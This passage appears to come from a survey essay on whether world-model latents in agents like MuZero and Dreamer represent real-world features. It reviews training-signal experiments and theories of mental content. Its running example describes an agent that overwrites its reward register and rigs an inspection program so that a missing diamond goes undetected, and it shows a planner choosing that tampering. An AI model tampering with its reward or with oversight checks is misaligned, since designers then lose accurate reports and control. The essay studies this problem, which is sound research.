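They propose certifying one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate one transition, its behaviour must imply a nearly correct probability for that transition. For P = 0.3, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound on the error is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 from the earlier formula. But their test uses the true probability as an input, so it can only certify transitions whose probabilities the tester already knows.

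Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the either-or goals are unnatural and instead study an agent with one reward function. They assume an observer who initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities and ask how much the observer learns from seeing an optimal policy. For n states and m actions, the observer learns exactly n log m bits for any non-constant reward function.

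In the earlier example with three states and two actions, the environment has 12 free numbers. An optimal policy for one reward conveys three bits about them, one for each state.

### From many goals to one reward

MuZero is much closer to Harwood and colleagues' agent than to the one in the 2025 theorem. It does not take a goal as input, so nobody can give it a choice between the goals of at most three successes and more than three. Winning at Go involves many smaller goals, such as capturing a group or protecting a corner, but MuZero pursues these only when they help it win and doesn't have to be good at them otherwise. MuZero therefore does not satisfy the theorem's premise, and the theorem's conclusion does not carry over to it.

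MuZero predicts rewards and values as well as a policy, so its latents may contain far more about the environment than we can infer from its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that when context is hidden, we need theorems about what an agent's memory must retain from its history, as well as about its policy. For MuZero, the question is which histories the encoder h must map to different latents.

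The cart is a better guide here than the either-or goals. Suppose a model correctly predicts the expected reward for every sequence of actions. If two histories lead to different expected rewards for some sequence, the model must give them different latents. This is Nayebi's idea with rewards as the only outcomes tested, and it needs just one reward function. The latent must therefore reflect most stones on a Go board and the cart's velocity, but it need not reflect the temperature of the room.

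MuZero's training only partly satisfies the premise, because the data contain no evidence of a cause that matters only after actions the agent never tries. A latent may also omit a cause whose effects are rare (as with the occasional inspections of the diamond's room) or random (as in Jiang's example of the two doors).

Within these limits, the argument is useful to a designer. If the diamond affects future reward, and the agent tries actions that reveal its effects, then predicting reward accurately requires a latent that tracks the diamond, even in the dark. This meets the condition that training must favor a latent that represents the relevant feature.

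The camera, the program and the register also cause reward, so the latent has to track their condition. Once a picture permanently covers the camera, the same argument requires the latent to track the picture instead of the diamond.

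## The view that latents need a training signal besides reward

The sceptic and the sceptic's opponents argue about what MuZero's loss guarantees, while other researchers change the loss. A latent that also has to predict the next observation, or the next latent, may have to record things that don't affect reward. In the fully tampered room, where the agent has rigged both the reward register and the inspection program, a camera image could still show that the diamond is gone.

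Most people who add such signals want higher scores from less data, not a basis for utility functions. But their theorems show what information a latent must keep to satisfy each signal, and their experiments show the drawbacks of adding it.

### Three conditions on a latent

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare three conditions that an encoder, the function from histories to latents, can meet:

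- A value-sufficient latent is enough for optimal value. Two histories may share one only if each action has the same best achievable value after both.
- A self-predictive latent, together with the chosen action, predicts the expected reward and the next latent as well as the whole history does.
- An observation-predictive latent, together with the chosen action, predicts the expected reward and the next observation as well as the whole history does. The agent must also be able to compute the next latent from the current one, the action and the new observation.

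Every observation-predictive latent is self-predictive, because it can predict the next observation and therefore the next latent. Every self-predictive latent is value-sufficient, because it can predict the reward and the next latent at each step of any plan. Neither implication holds in reverse.

Suppose an agent brings a diamond to a shop. Some shops pay 0.9 at once, and others pay 1 at the next step. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, selling is worth 0.9 in both, and leaving without selling is worth nothing. Each shop also has either red or blue walls, which makes four kinds of shop. The walls stay in view, but their colour affects only what the agent sees.

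| Type of latent | Must separate prompt from slow payment? | Must separate red from blue? | Fewest latents for the four shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-sufficient | No | No | 1 |
| Self-predictive | Yes | No | 2 |
| Observation-predictive | Yes | Yes | 4 |

MuZero predicts each reward separately, so it has to distinguish prompt shops from slow ones, but its loss doesn't include self-prediction. Ni and colleagues list MuZero as learning optimal values and rewards, and list its type of latent as "unknown".

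They also prove that self-prediction can take the place of reward prediction. If a latent gives the correct optimal values Q and predicts the next latent z′, the expected reward follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\right]$$

For selling, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.9 in a prompt shop and 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 in a slow one.

A self-predictive latent may leave out the colour of the walls, which stands for anything that has no bearing on reward. It may also leave out the diamond in the fully tampered room, because one latent for both cases would predict the reward and the next latent correctly. In principle, then, adding self-prediction to MuZero's loss doesn't force the latents to record anything irrelevant to reward, and only predicting observations does.

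Self-prediction constrains whatever the latents already contain. Suppose the walls are red and an encoder records their colour. MuZero's dynamics function could still predict that the walls turn blue after every action. Self-prediction penalises this error, because the encoding of the next real observation will record them as red. Training can then remove the penalty either by teaching the dynamics function to predict the colour, which is what a designer would want, or by making the encoder stop recording it.

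### Why self-prediction can't stand alone

In the extreme case, the encoder gives every history the same latent. The next latent is then always the same too, so the self-prediction loss is zero even though the latent contains no information.

Predicting reward prevents latents from collapsing together wherever rewards differ. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple agent that predicted rewards and next latents while it learned to control simulated robots with distracting videos playing in the background. When reward prediction was removed, the latents collapsed. The agent was still learning values, but its value estimates were probably too noisy early in training to prevent the collapse.

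Many agents also use a stop-gradient, which holds the target latent fixed while the network learns to predict it. A one-number example shows why this helps. Let the observation o have an average square of 1, and let the next observation o′ equal half of o plus noise, with the same average square. The encoder multiplies the observation by a weight w, and the model predicts that the next latent will be half the current one, which is the best fit. The average loss is

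$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac12 wo-wo'\right)^2\right]=\tfrac34w^2$$

so training can reduce it to zero by shrinking w to zero. Now hold the target fixed at its value for w = 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac12 wo-o'\right)^2\right]=\tfrac14w^2-\tfrac12w+1$$

This is lowest at w = 1, so the weight stays where it is.

Ni and colleagues prove a similar result for linear encoders with many dimensions. If the latent dynamics stay at their best fit throughout training, the latent keeps as many independent dimensions as it started with, although the theorem doesn't establish which features of the world they encode. In experiments with simulated robots, 50-dimensional latents lost many of their independent dimensions without the stop-gradient, and the agents scored lower.

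Reward can't keep latents from collapsing while it stays at zero, and Tomar and colleagues suggest reconstruction for such cases. Ni and colleagues' results on 20 small grid puzzles that give reward only on completion fit this advice. Agents with observation-predictive latents learned best, followed by those with self-predictive latents, then those trained on value alone. The value-only agents' latents also lost dimensions during training.

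### Accurate models that plan badly

If reward provides too little training signal, the obvious remedy is to train the model to predict everything. The main objection to this is objective mismatch, a term Lambert, Amos and colleagues introduced in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the method they studied, one program fits a model to maximize the probability of the recorded next states, and a separate planner uses the model to look for rewarding actions. The fitting program has no information about which predictions the planner will rely on.

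Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they measured the likelihood it assigned to test data and the average reward over ten trials of a planner that used it. Some test data came from expert runs, some from the agents' own learning, and some from across the whole range of states. On expert data, models that assigned higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the possible states, and data from the whole range showed no clear relationship.

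They also used a search program to look for changes to a cartpole model that would lower the planner's reward without lowering the model's likelihood. By adjusting only the last layer of the network, about 1 per cent of its parameters, the program cut the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly raising the likelihood. The two models led to similar plans except around a single time step. Likelihood averages over all the recorded transitions, so it can stay high even when one bad prediction ruins a plan.

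Theory does connect accuracy with control, but only loosely. Wei and colleagues cite a bound for a policy that also collected the training data. If ε is the average divergence between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, then the model's estimate of the policy's return is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, returns can reach 100. To guarantee an error below 1, ε would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The guarantee would cover a perfect model, but it provides little assurance about one that is only good.

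As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near an expert's path. This helped on cartpole when data were scarce, though results became more variable with larger data sets. Training only on points very close to the path made performance worse, because the model couldn't handle small departures from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

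A designer who replaces the reward with a utility function faces the same mismatch. Suppose diamonds get lost only in rare transitions, such as when the agent shakes a shelf. Errors in predicting those transitions barely change the model's average accuracy, but they could make every plan for keeping diamonds safe useless. Giving extra weight to the transitions that mattered for the old reward wouldn't help unless those transitions also matter for diamonds.

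### The case for narrower models, and against them

Value equivalence avoids the mismatch, and Wei and colleagues found it to be the most common approach in their survey of 46 papers. The experiments they review mostly support the claim that it makes better use of a small model's capacity. In one experiment, a loss that weighted prediction errors by their effect on value did better than maximum likelihood when researchers shrank the network or added distracting variables. The two losses led to similar models when the network was large enough and there were no distractions. Another method, which matched the direction in which the agent should change its policy, helped in a simple control problem with irrelevant variables but made no difference in simulated robot tasks.

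Researchers disagree about how much it matters that value-equivalent training can't identify the true model. Some see this as an advantage, because one of the wrong models may be easier to learn. But Wei and colleagues point to evidence that a value-equivalent model can become so inaccurate that it is no longer robust. Adding a loss for predicting the environment helps narrow down the possible models, but someone then has to decide how much accuracy to trade for value. Whether such models transfer well to new tasks is still an open question.

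Wei and colleagues warn that when a model is trained to predict correct values, its differences from reality aren't necessarily mistakes, and correcting it in some states but not others may make its values wrong. They add that a badly specified reward is probably harder to detect in agents of this kind. The counter that responds to fake diamonds is a badly specified reward, so a designer who used it to train such an agent would probably have more trouble finding the fault.

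*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* argues that a latent is better when it keeps what its role requires and discards what interferes with that role. The paper rejects the general rule that a latent should keep as much information as possible. It distinguishes six roles, including belief state, planning interface and memory. None of the six is serving as the input to a designer's utility function, but the argument extends naturally to that role. A latent for a diamond utility has to keep the diamonds and whatever the agent can do to them, and it can drop the wall colour. Reward prediction trains a latent to keep a different set of features, and image prediction trains it to keep a much larger set.

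The paper also warns that a model can predict recorded events accurately without predicting the effects of actions. A utility-maximising planner needs to predict those effects, so training on images helps it only if the recordings include a wide enough variety of actions.

### Removing one signal at a time

EfficientZero is a version of MuZero that adds self-prediction and two other changes. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed self-prediction to find out what it contributes. They reasoned that reward gives the model one number per step, often zero, while the encoding of the next observation gives it at least a few hundred numbers. EfficientZero therefore applies self-prediction at each of the five steps for which it unrolls its model.

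Each agent trained on about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, EfficientZero averaged 1.94 and MuZero 0.56. Without self-prediction, EfficientZero's mean fell to 0.88 and its median fell from 1.09 to 0.34. Removing either of EfficientZero's other two changes to MuZero left the mean at about 1.5. These results come from training on little data, whereas the original MuZero set its Atari record with far more. Ye and colleagues report that self-prediction still made training faster when data were plentiful.

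Part of the benefit of self-prediction may depend on image augmentation, which randomly alters training images. EfficientZero also uses augmentation. Tomar and colleagues found that without it, a self-predicting agent did no better on Atari than a plain one. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) tested a world model without reconstruction on five Atari games. Removing augmentation led to poor results in all five, and removing the term that ties successive latents together lowered the score in most.

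The Dreamer agents combine reconstruction with predictions of the reward and the next latent. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested the third version, DreamerV3, on 14 tasks by stopping gradients. When they stopped the reward and value gradients, the agent could still learn to predict rewards and values from the latents, but errors in these predictions no longer changed the latents. In another run, they stopped the reconstruction gradients instead. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

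An earlier test on DreamerV2 had more mixed results. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), stopping only the reward gradients raised the score on 15 games, lowered it on 22 and made no difference on 18.

These results weaken the sceptic's complaint that a faulty reward shapes the latents that are supposed to reveal the fault. This happens in MuZero, but a designer using Dreamer could stop the reward from shaping the latents directly, with little or no loss of performance on many tasks. The reward would still have some influence, because the agent's policy is trained to maximize it, and the policy determines which parts of the world appear in the model's training data.

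Two later agents replaced Dreamer's reconstruction with other signals. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) borrowed value prediction from MuZero and added a network that predicts which action the agent has just taken. It averaged 785 on 20 simulated control tasks, compared with 740 for DreamerV3. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trained its model to predict an encoding of the next image. On Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements, it scored 16.2 per cent and DreamerV3 scored 14.5, a difference small enough to be chance. Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward, 9.8 compared with 11.7.

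The table shows how removing training signals affected scores in experiments by Ye and colleagues, Burchi and Timofte, and Hauri and Zenke. Scores are comparable only within a benchmark.

| Agent and benchmark | Signal removed | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero, Atari | Self-prediction | 1.94 | 0.88 |
| MuDreamer, control tasks | Value prediction | 785 | 629 |
| MuDreamer, control tasks | Action prediction | 785 | 648 |
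| MuDreamer, control tasks | Value and action prediction | 785 | 505 |
| Dreamer-CDP, Crafter | Prediction of the next encoding | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| Dreamer-CDP, Crafter | Reward gradients | 16.2 | 12.7 |

The signal that matters most depends on the environment. In Crafter, where rewards are sparse, removing the reward gradients hurt performance much less than removing the prediction of the next encoding. MuDreamer scored only 7.3 in Crafter, which Hauri and Zenke attribute to how little its actions reveal there. In the control tasks, value prediction mattered about as much as action prediction. None of the Dreamer variants tests MuZero's loss alone, because even with signals removed they keep a term that matches predicted latents to encoded ones. Dreamer-CDP also depends on that term, and its score fell to 6.3 without it.

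### Moving backgrounds and small objects

Reconstruction works less well when much of the image is irrelevant to the task. Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds of the control tasks with videos of driving cars. DreamerV3's average score fell from 740 to 84, not far above the 48 that random actions earn. MuDreamer still averaged 517.

One task is to catch a ball in a cup. With a plain background, DreamerV3 scored 957 and MuDreamer 931. With video backgrounds, DreamerV3 scored 28, slightly worse than random play, and MuDreamer 905. The ball takes up so little of the image that a decoder can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and a moving background adds much more to reconstruct. A decoder could leave out a diamond in the same way. A diamond covering 10 pixels of a 64-by-64 image makes up about 0.24 per cent of it. Observation prediction guarantees that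 a latent records the diamond only if the prediction is exact, and real models' predictions are approximate.

Tomar and colleagues had found the same weakness in an earlier version of Dreamer. With background videos, it failed on some tasks and did worse than their simple agent on most. The simple agent predicted only rewards and next latents. But an agent whose latents were trained to match values instead also did worse than the simple agent, perhaps because the value estimates were noisy.

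Reward doesn't reliably filter out noise either. Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations of simulated robots. As the noise increased, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than self-predicting ones, as expected. To the researchers' surprise, agents trained on value alone, which had no need to predict the noise, did even worse than those that predicted observations.

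In the ball-and-cup task, Tomar and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the decoder rebuilt only the relevant objects, on a black background. This performed well even though rewards were sparse. A designer could similarly make latents keep information about diamonds by training a decoder to draw only diamonds. But the designer would need training images with the diamonds already marked, and the paper leaves open how to separate relevant from irrelevant parts in general. The method also can't help with a fake that looks exactly like a diamond, unless the labels come from people who have checked the object by other means.

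### People at the side of the road

All these comparisons measure how much reward an agent earns or how quickly it learns to earn it. Such scores can't show whether the latents have lost information that doesn't affect reward. The added signals raise scores because they help latents capture what reward depends on, and the sceptic never denied that latents could do this.

Tests with distracting backgrounds even count some loss of information as success. Tomar and colleagues describe a self-driving car that changes lanes while people walk along the side of the road. They treat the people as background and want latents that ignore them. This makes sense if the reward covers everything that matters. But suppose the designer forgot to include pedestrians in the reward and later writes a utility function to protect them. That function would need latents that record where the people are, and a model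 that passed the test might have discarded that information.

A model trained to predict camera images is more likely to encode the pedestrians in its latent. The designer would still have to find the part that encodes them and determine whether it represents the people themselves or only their appearance on camera.

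## What makes an internal state about one thing and not another

Whether a latent represents pedestrians or only their appearance on camera is a question about reference, a word that engineers and philosophers use differently. An engineer may say that a latent refers to a diamond if a probe can read the diamond's presence from it. Philosophers also require that the state can be wrong about what it refers to. Smoke carries information about fire, but if someone sees smoke from a fog machine and believes there is a fire, only their belief is mistaken.

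The content of a belief or desire is what it is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a theory of content has to explain how mental states can be about things at all, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. The explanation can't rely on states that already have meaning, because it would then be circular.

These theories disagree about the room with the diamond and the reward register. Suppose a trained encoder produces the same latent, L, in state D, where the diamond is present, and in state T, where the diamond is gone and the agent has overwritten the register with a 1. L is wrong in T if it is about the diamond, but right in both states if it is about the register.

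### Causes, information and the disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory, and Robert Cummins's chapter *Covariance II* sets out its two immediate problems. Some things that aren't cats cause the mental symbol for cats, and some cats don't.

Fodor named the first of these the disjunction problem in 1984. If a blow to the head can make someone think of a dog, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, why does the thought mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head"? Likewise, D and T both cause L, so under the crude theory L means "diamond or overwritten register". L is then never wrong, because the cause of any apparent mistake can be counted as part of what L means.

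Fred Dretske started from information instead. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, it is certain to be so. Suppose the encoder has produced L 90 times in D and 10 times in T. Given L, the probability of a diamond is 0.9, but the probability that the register holds 1 is exactly 1. So L carries information about the register and not about the diamond. If T had never occurred, L would have indicated both the diamond and the register perfectly.

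Dretske later added the idea of function to make room for error. Feser (2010) explains it with a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody is there. We still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because telling us so is the doorbell's function. A doorbell gets its function from us, but Dretske thought that internal states could acquire functions through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the process with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

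1. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation, since pecking at red pellets brings food.

As Stich summarises the theory, the state comes to cause the movement because it indicates something, and indicating that thing becomes its function. If the bird later pecks at a red button, its visual state has misrepresented the button as a pellet.

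If T never occurred during training, a follower of Dretske could treat L in the same way. The agent learned to wait after L while L indicated a diamond, so L in T is an error. But L also indicated a register holding 1 while the agent was learning this, and if L is about the register, there is no error. It also seems arbitrary to make the verdict depend on when T first occurred, because if T had occurred during training, waiting would have earned the same reward and the agent would have learned the same response. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to establish that misrepresentation is possible.

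Fodor's own solution was to ask which causal links depend on which others. Fake diamonds make people think of diamonds only because real ones do, but real ones would do so even if there were no fakes. The thought is therefore about real diamonds.

By Fodor's test, L is about the register rather than the diamond. If the program stopped detecting diamonds and the agent trained again, an overwritten register would still give a reward of 1, so T would still produce a latent with L's role. If someone made the register impossible to overwrite, diamonds would still lead T to produce one. L's link to diamonds and its link to overwriting therefore don't depend on each other, but both depend on the register's connection to reward. Slater doubts that this theory succeeds either.

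### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories explain what a representation is about mainly by appeal to function. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) sets out Ruth Millikan's version, in which a representation passes between a sender that produces it and a receiver that acts on it. The sender and receiver each have a proper function, which is an outcome for which some process selected them. That process may be natural selection, deliberate design or reinforcement learning.

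David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the idea to monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. A call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. A leopard alarm with no leopard is therefore false, even if such alarms are common.

In MuZero, the encoder h is the sender, and the receivers are the networks and the search that use its latents. When they receive L, they predict a reward of 1 and select waiting. The prediction is correct in both D and T, and waiting yields as much reward as any policy could. Their success depends on the register continuing to give a reward of 1, so L is about that condition, and its occurrence in T is not an error.

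Inspections could change this. Suppose the agent inspected often during training, and the receivers learned to predict a reward of 1 for inspecting after L. This prediction fails in T, and the agent loses reward. The agent's success with L then depends on the diamond being there, which is a reason to say that L is about the diamond and is wrong in T. If the agent has also tampered with the inspection program, the prediction succeeds again and this reason no longer applies.

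According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories of content is that functions are not determinate enough to fix content. The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. Its detector responds to small dark moving things, those things are usually flies, and flies are food. Natural selection favoured the detector because all three went together. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* takes its title from two of the rival answers about what the detector represents. Certain bacteria raise the same difficulty. Magnets inside them line up with the Earth's magnetic field and lead them down to oxygen-free water, where they thrive, so a magnet might indicate magnetic north, the direction down, or safe water.

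Theorists who focus on what the receiver needs tend to say that the frog's internal state is about food and the bacterium's is about safe water. Those who focus on what triggers the sender say that the states are about dark dots and magnetic north. The chain for L runs from some pattern in the agent's history, through the diamond, to the reward. The pattern corresponds to the dark dots, the diamond to the fly, and the reward to food. Since the diamond is in the middle of the chain, neither approach makes it the obvious answer.

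### Matching relations

A map represents a university by sharing its spatial relations. If an accurate map shows one department closer to the cricket pitch than another, the real department is closer too. Pain and Mann describe a similar theory for learned models, in which the probabilities linking the model's variables resemble the causal relations between things in the world. If a rat has learned that pressing a lever brings food, a change in the part of its model that stands for the lever should affect the part that stands for food.

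This theory suits a world model better than the others do, because such a model learns dynamics. Applying the theory to L means checking what the model predicts after each action. If it predicts that waiting gives a reward of 1 and leads back to L, it matches D and T equally well. If it also predicts that inspecting gives a reward of 1 and leads back to L, it matches only D, so L is about the diamond state and applying L to T is an error.

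Training on both states would give L a predicted reward between the two true ones. The reward for inspecting is 1 in D and 0 in T, so with 90 occurrences of D for every 10 of T, and inspections equally likely in each, the best single prediction is 0.9. L then describes neither state exactly, although it is much closer to D.

Once the agent has rigged the inspection program, swapping D and T leaves every reward and transition unchanged. So even if the encoder gave D and T separate latents, the structure of rewards and transitions would not determine which latent was about the diamond.

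A more general problem is that a structural match alone cannot determine what latents refer to, because some mapping between two sets of things is trivially easy to find. Any five latents correspond one to one with five diamonds or five teaspoons, and we can always define relations among the teaspoons to match those among the latents. A structural theory must therefore also appeal to causes or history to determine which match counts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside language models are about anything beyond text. They report that large models arrange colour words much as the colours themselves are arranged, but they deny that this is enough for reference. What else a structural representation requires is still disputed, and Shea (2021) responds to the philosopher Elisabeth Camp on this point in *Representation in Cognitive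 Science*.

| Theory | What L is about | Is L wrong in T? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | The register holding 1 | No | Nothing: a state can't be wrong about what it is certain to indicate |
| Function acquired in learning | Diamond or register, if training never included T | Only on the diamond reading | Training in which the register sometimes failed to respond to a diamond |
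| Function for the receiver | A register that will keep paying 1 | No | Frequent inspections that expose tampering |
| Structural match | Whichever state fits the model's predictions | Yes, if the model predicts 1 for inspecting | Tampering with the inspection program |

### What a reward prediction is about

Nicholas Shea applied a theory of content to reward learning. He examined an experiment in which monkeys received fruit juice about a second after a light or sound. When juice arrived without warning, certain dopamine neurons fired more. Once the monkeys had learned the pattern, the neurons fired at the signal and didn't respond to the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped. The neurons were therefore registering the difference between the reward that arrived and the reward the animal expected, rather than reward alone. This difference is called the reward prediction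 error.

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a reward prediction error signal has two kinds of content. It indicates how much the current feedback differs from the animal's expectation, and it instructs the brain to revise that expectation up or down. The signal is "metarepresentational" because its correctness depends on what another representation means. It is like a remark that the price on a tag is higher than last week, which concerns the tag's content, rather than a remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer, which concerns only its form.

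MuZero's training program also compares predicted with observed reward and adjusts the network accordingly. In T, the predicted reward after waiting is 1 and the observed reward is 1, so the error is zero. The error signal doesn't measure whether the diamond is missing. On Shea's account, zero is the correct error, because the expectation was about the reward that the action would bring, and that reward came.

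This supports the sceptic about MuZero's reward predictions, but not necessarily about its latents. A car's fuel warning light may depend on a float in the tank, and the float can have the function of tracking the fuel level even though the light's function is to make the driver stop for petrol. Similarly, the network's output could be about reward while the latent that produces it is about whatever brings the reward. MuZero also differs from the monkeys in that the training program computes its error outside the network, and the agent doesn't use that error when it plays.

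Even in animals, what reward corresponds to is disputed. De Font Reaulx contrasts the view that reward comes only from innate sources, such as food and sex, with the view that it can also come from achieving acquired goals, such as truth or the well-being of one's children. An animal that found its children's well-being itself rewarding would have no such gap between its reward and its goal, whereas MuZero's reward is just the number it receives.

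### Tracking reward or what it was chosen to mark

The argument that L is about reward starts with how learning gives parts of a system their functions. Butlin, following Shea, holds that learning from feedback works like natural selection. It preserves features that have certain effects, and producing those effects becomes their function. Training preserves L because L helps the network predict reward and get more of it. Training includes no check on the diamond, so if overwriting the register gives a reward of 1, training also preserves whatever led the agent to overwrite it.

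Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Shea excludes the leak by limiting functions to those that arise from a few kinds of process, one of which is learning from feedback. Someone who holds that the agent's state is about the diamond can't dismiss tampering in the same way, because an agent that learns from an overwritten register is still learning from feedback.

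Butlin also distinguishes a part's function from a whole system's goal. The image classifier AlexNet has parts with functions, but it has no goal, because its answers don't affect which image comes next. A reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions based on what they make possible later, and its goal is greater reward over a whole episode. Butlin's example is an agent that plays an Atari game with the score as its reward. MuZero meets the same conditions, so on this account it pursues reward, whatever its designer wanted. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that systems which search forward through a model can act for reasons.

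The best argument that the state refers to the diamond comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière's work on language models. They hold that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others, and language models learn about things from people in a similar way.

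Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is what it does immediately, from its ultimate function, which is what it is for. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next word, which concerns only text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions become the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the language model the ultimate function of producing true statements. The model's success then depends on how the world is, so a false statement counts as a failure.

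The parallel with the diamond is close. L's proximate function would be to predict the register, and its ultimate function would be to help the agent keep a diamond in the room, which is why the designer chose that reward. L would be wrong in T even if T were common. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them little harm, and that the alarm is still about predators.

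But the parallel also exposes a weakness in the argument. The language model's reward comes from predicted rankings, and people sometimes rank a convincing falsehood above the truth. If raters can't tell the two apart, training favours both equally. In their Brains Blog post, written after the paper's publication in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set the condition that training preserved a state because the information it carried led to success. Information about diamonds met this condition only as long as diamonds made the register give reward.

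Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model's connection to the world derives from that of its human raters. Teleosemantics gets its credibility from animals such as the frog, whose detector had to track flies because frogs that struck at shadows or pellets went hungry. A language model is instead selected for linguistic adequacy. The objection applies less directly to MuZero, which acts in its environment and observes the results. But in T, MuZero keeps receiving the reward that shapes it, and only the designer is worse off.

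*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* raises a different objection, that words need a speaker's intentions to settle which of several meanings they have, and that language models have no such intentions. This matters less for latents, because nobody utters them. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, raised a problem that does apply to latents. Engineers also tune the internal states of ordinary feedback controllers, like those that regulate temperature, so that they guide successful behaviour. If being tuned in this way is enough for a state to refer to something, then the internal states of a great many simple devices refer too.

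The history of training can favour one reading over the other. If tampering produced reward during training, L is in the network partly because it predicted reward in T, and the case that L is about reward is stronger. If tampering never occurred, the diamond was a cause of every reward that L helped to predict, and both readings fit. The designer's intention doesn't decide between them by itself, because the function it gives L depends on the people who use it, as a doorbell's does.

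Besides intending a latent to be about diamonds, a designer can select networks by checking on the diamond. Suppose people enter the room after each training run, discard every network that has lost the diamond, and continue training the others. Whether a network is kept now depends partly on the diamond itself, so the diamond has a place in the network's selection history that doesn't depend on the register. This would be the strongest ground for saying that a reward-trained latent is about diamonds, but it requires the inspections the designer hoped to avoid.

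### Reference and usability

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Successful reference achieves surprisingly little for a utility function.

Suppose L is about the diamond after all, and a utility function gives 1 whenever the agent is in a state with latent L. The agent can reach D in ten steps by fetching a diamond or T in one step by overwriting the register. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting score of 1 is worth 10 on arrival, so the planner compares

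$$0.9^{10}\times 10\approx 3.5\quad\text{for D}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times 10=9\quad\text{for T}$$

It chooses T. Classifying L in T as a misrepresentation only means that the agent overwrites the register in error, and doesn't change either number.

Theories based on history separate what a latent is about from how a planner uses it even more clearly. Butlin accepts that an exact replica of a human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent, because it has no history of learning. If content also depends on such a history, a chance copy of MuZero's weights would have latents that are about nothing, even though the vectors would be the same and a planner using them would choose the same moves.

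A latent can also refer to diamonds in a form that no designer could use. For example, 40 of its numbers could encode whether a diamond is present by whether an even or odd number of them are positive. Later layers might decode this parity and rely on it, which would satisfy a teleosemantic theory, but a linear probe would detect the diamond no better than chance. The designer would still face the pointers problem of finding which part of the model corresponds to a human concept, even though the right part exists.

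The content may also match no human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's contents could be partly "alien", tracking features that matter for reward or control without sorting the world into the categories people use. L might be about whatever keeps the register at 1, a category that includes diamonds, some forgeries and a certain kind of sabotage. A utility function defined on L would be about the world in a sense, but it wouldn't be the utility function the designer wanted.

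Conversely, a latent can be useful even if nobody can say what it is about. If the register sits in a locked cabinet that the agent can't open, and the program never mistakes anything else for a diamond, then L occurs only when the diamond is present. The utility function would then give the right score in every state the agent can reach, even if philosophers still disagreed over whether L means "diamond" or "register at 1". The designer could use L even if it had no content at all, as radical enactivists would say, since they think that controlling action doesn't require representations. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) replies that reinforcement learning can be given a representational interpretation.

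The designer needs something narrower than reference and easier to test. D and T must have different latents, in imagined states as well as observed ones, and the utility function must depend on the difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when someone intervenes on an internal state. A researcher could replace the latent for D with the latent for T during planning and see whether the agent's choice changes. If it doesn't, the network may contain the distinction without using it.

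## What trained MuZero networks have been found to contain

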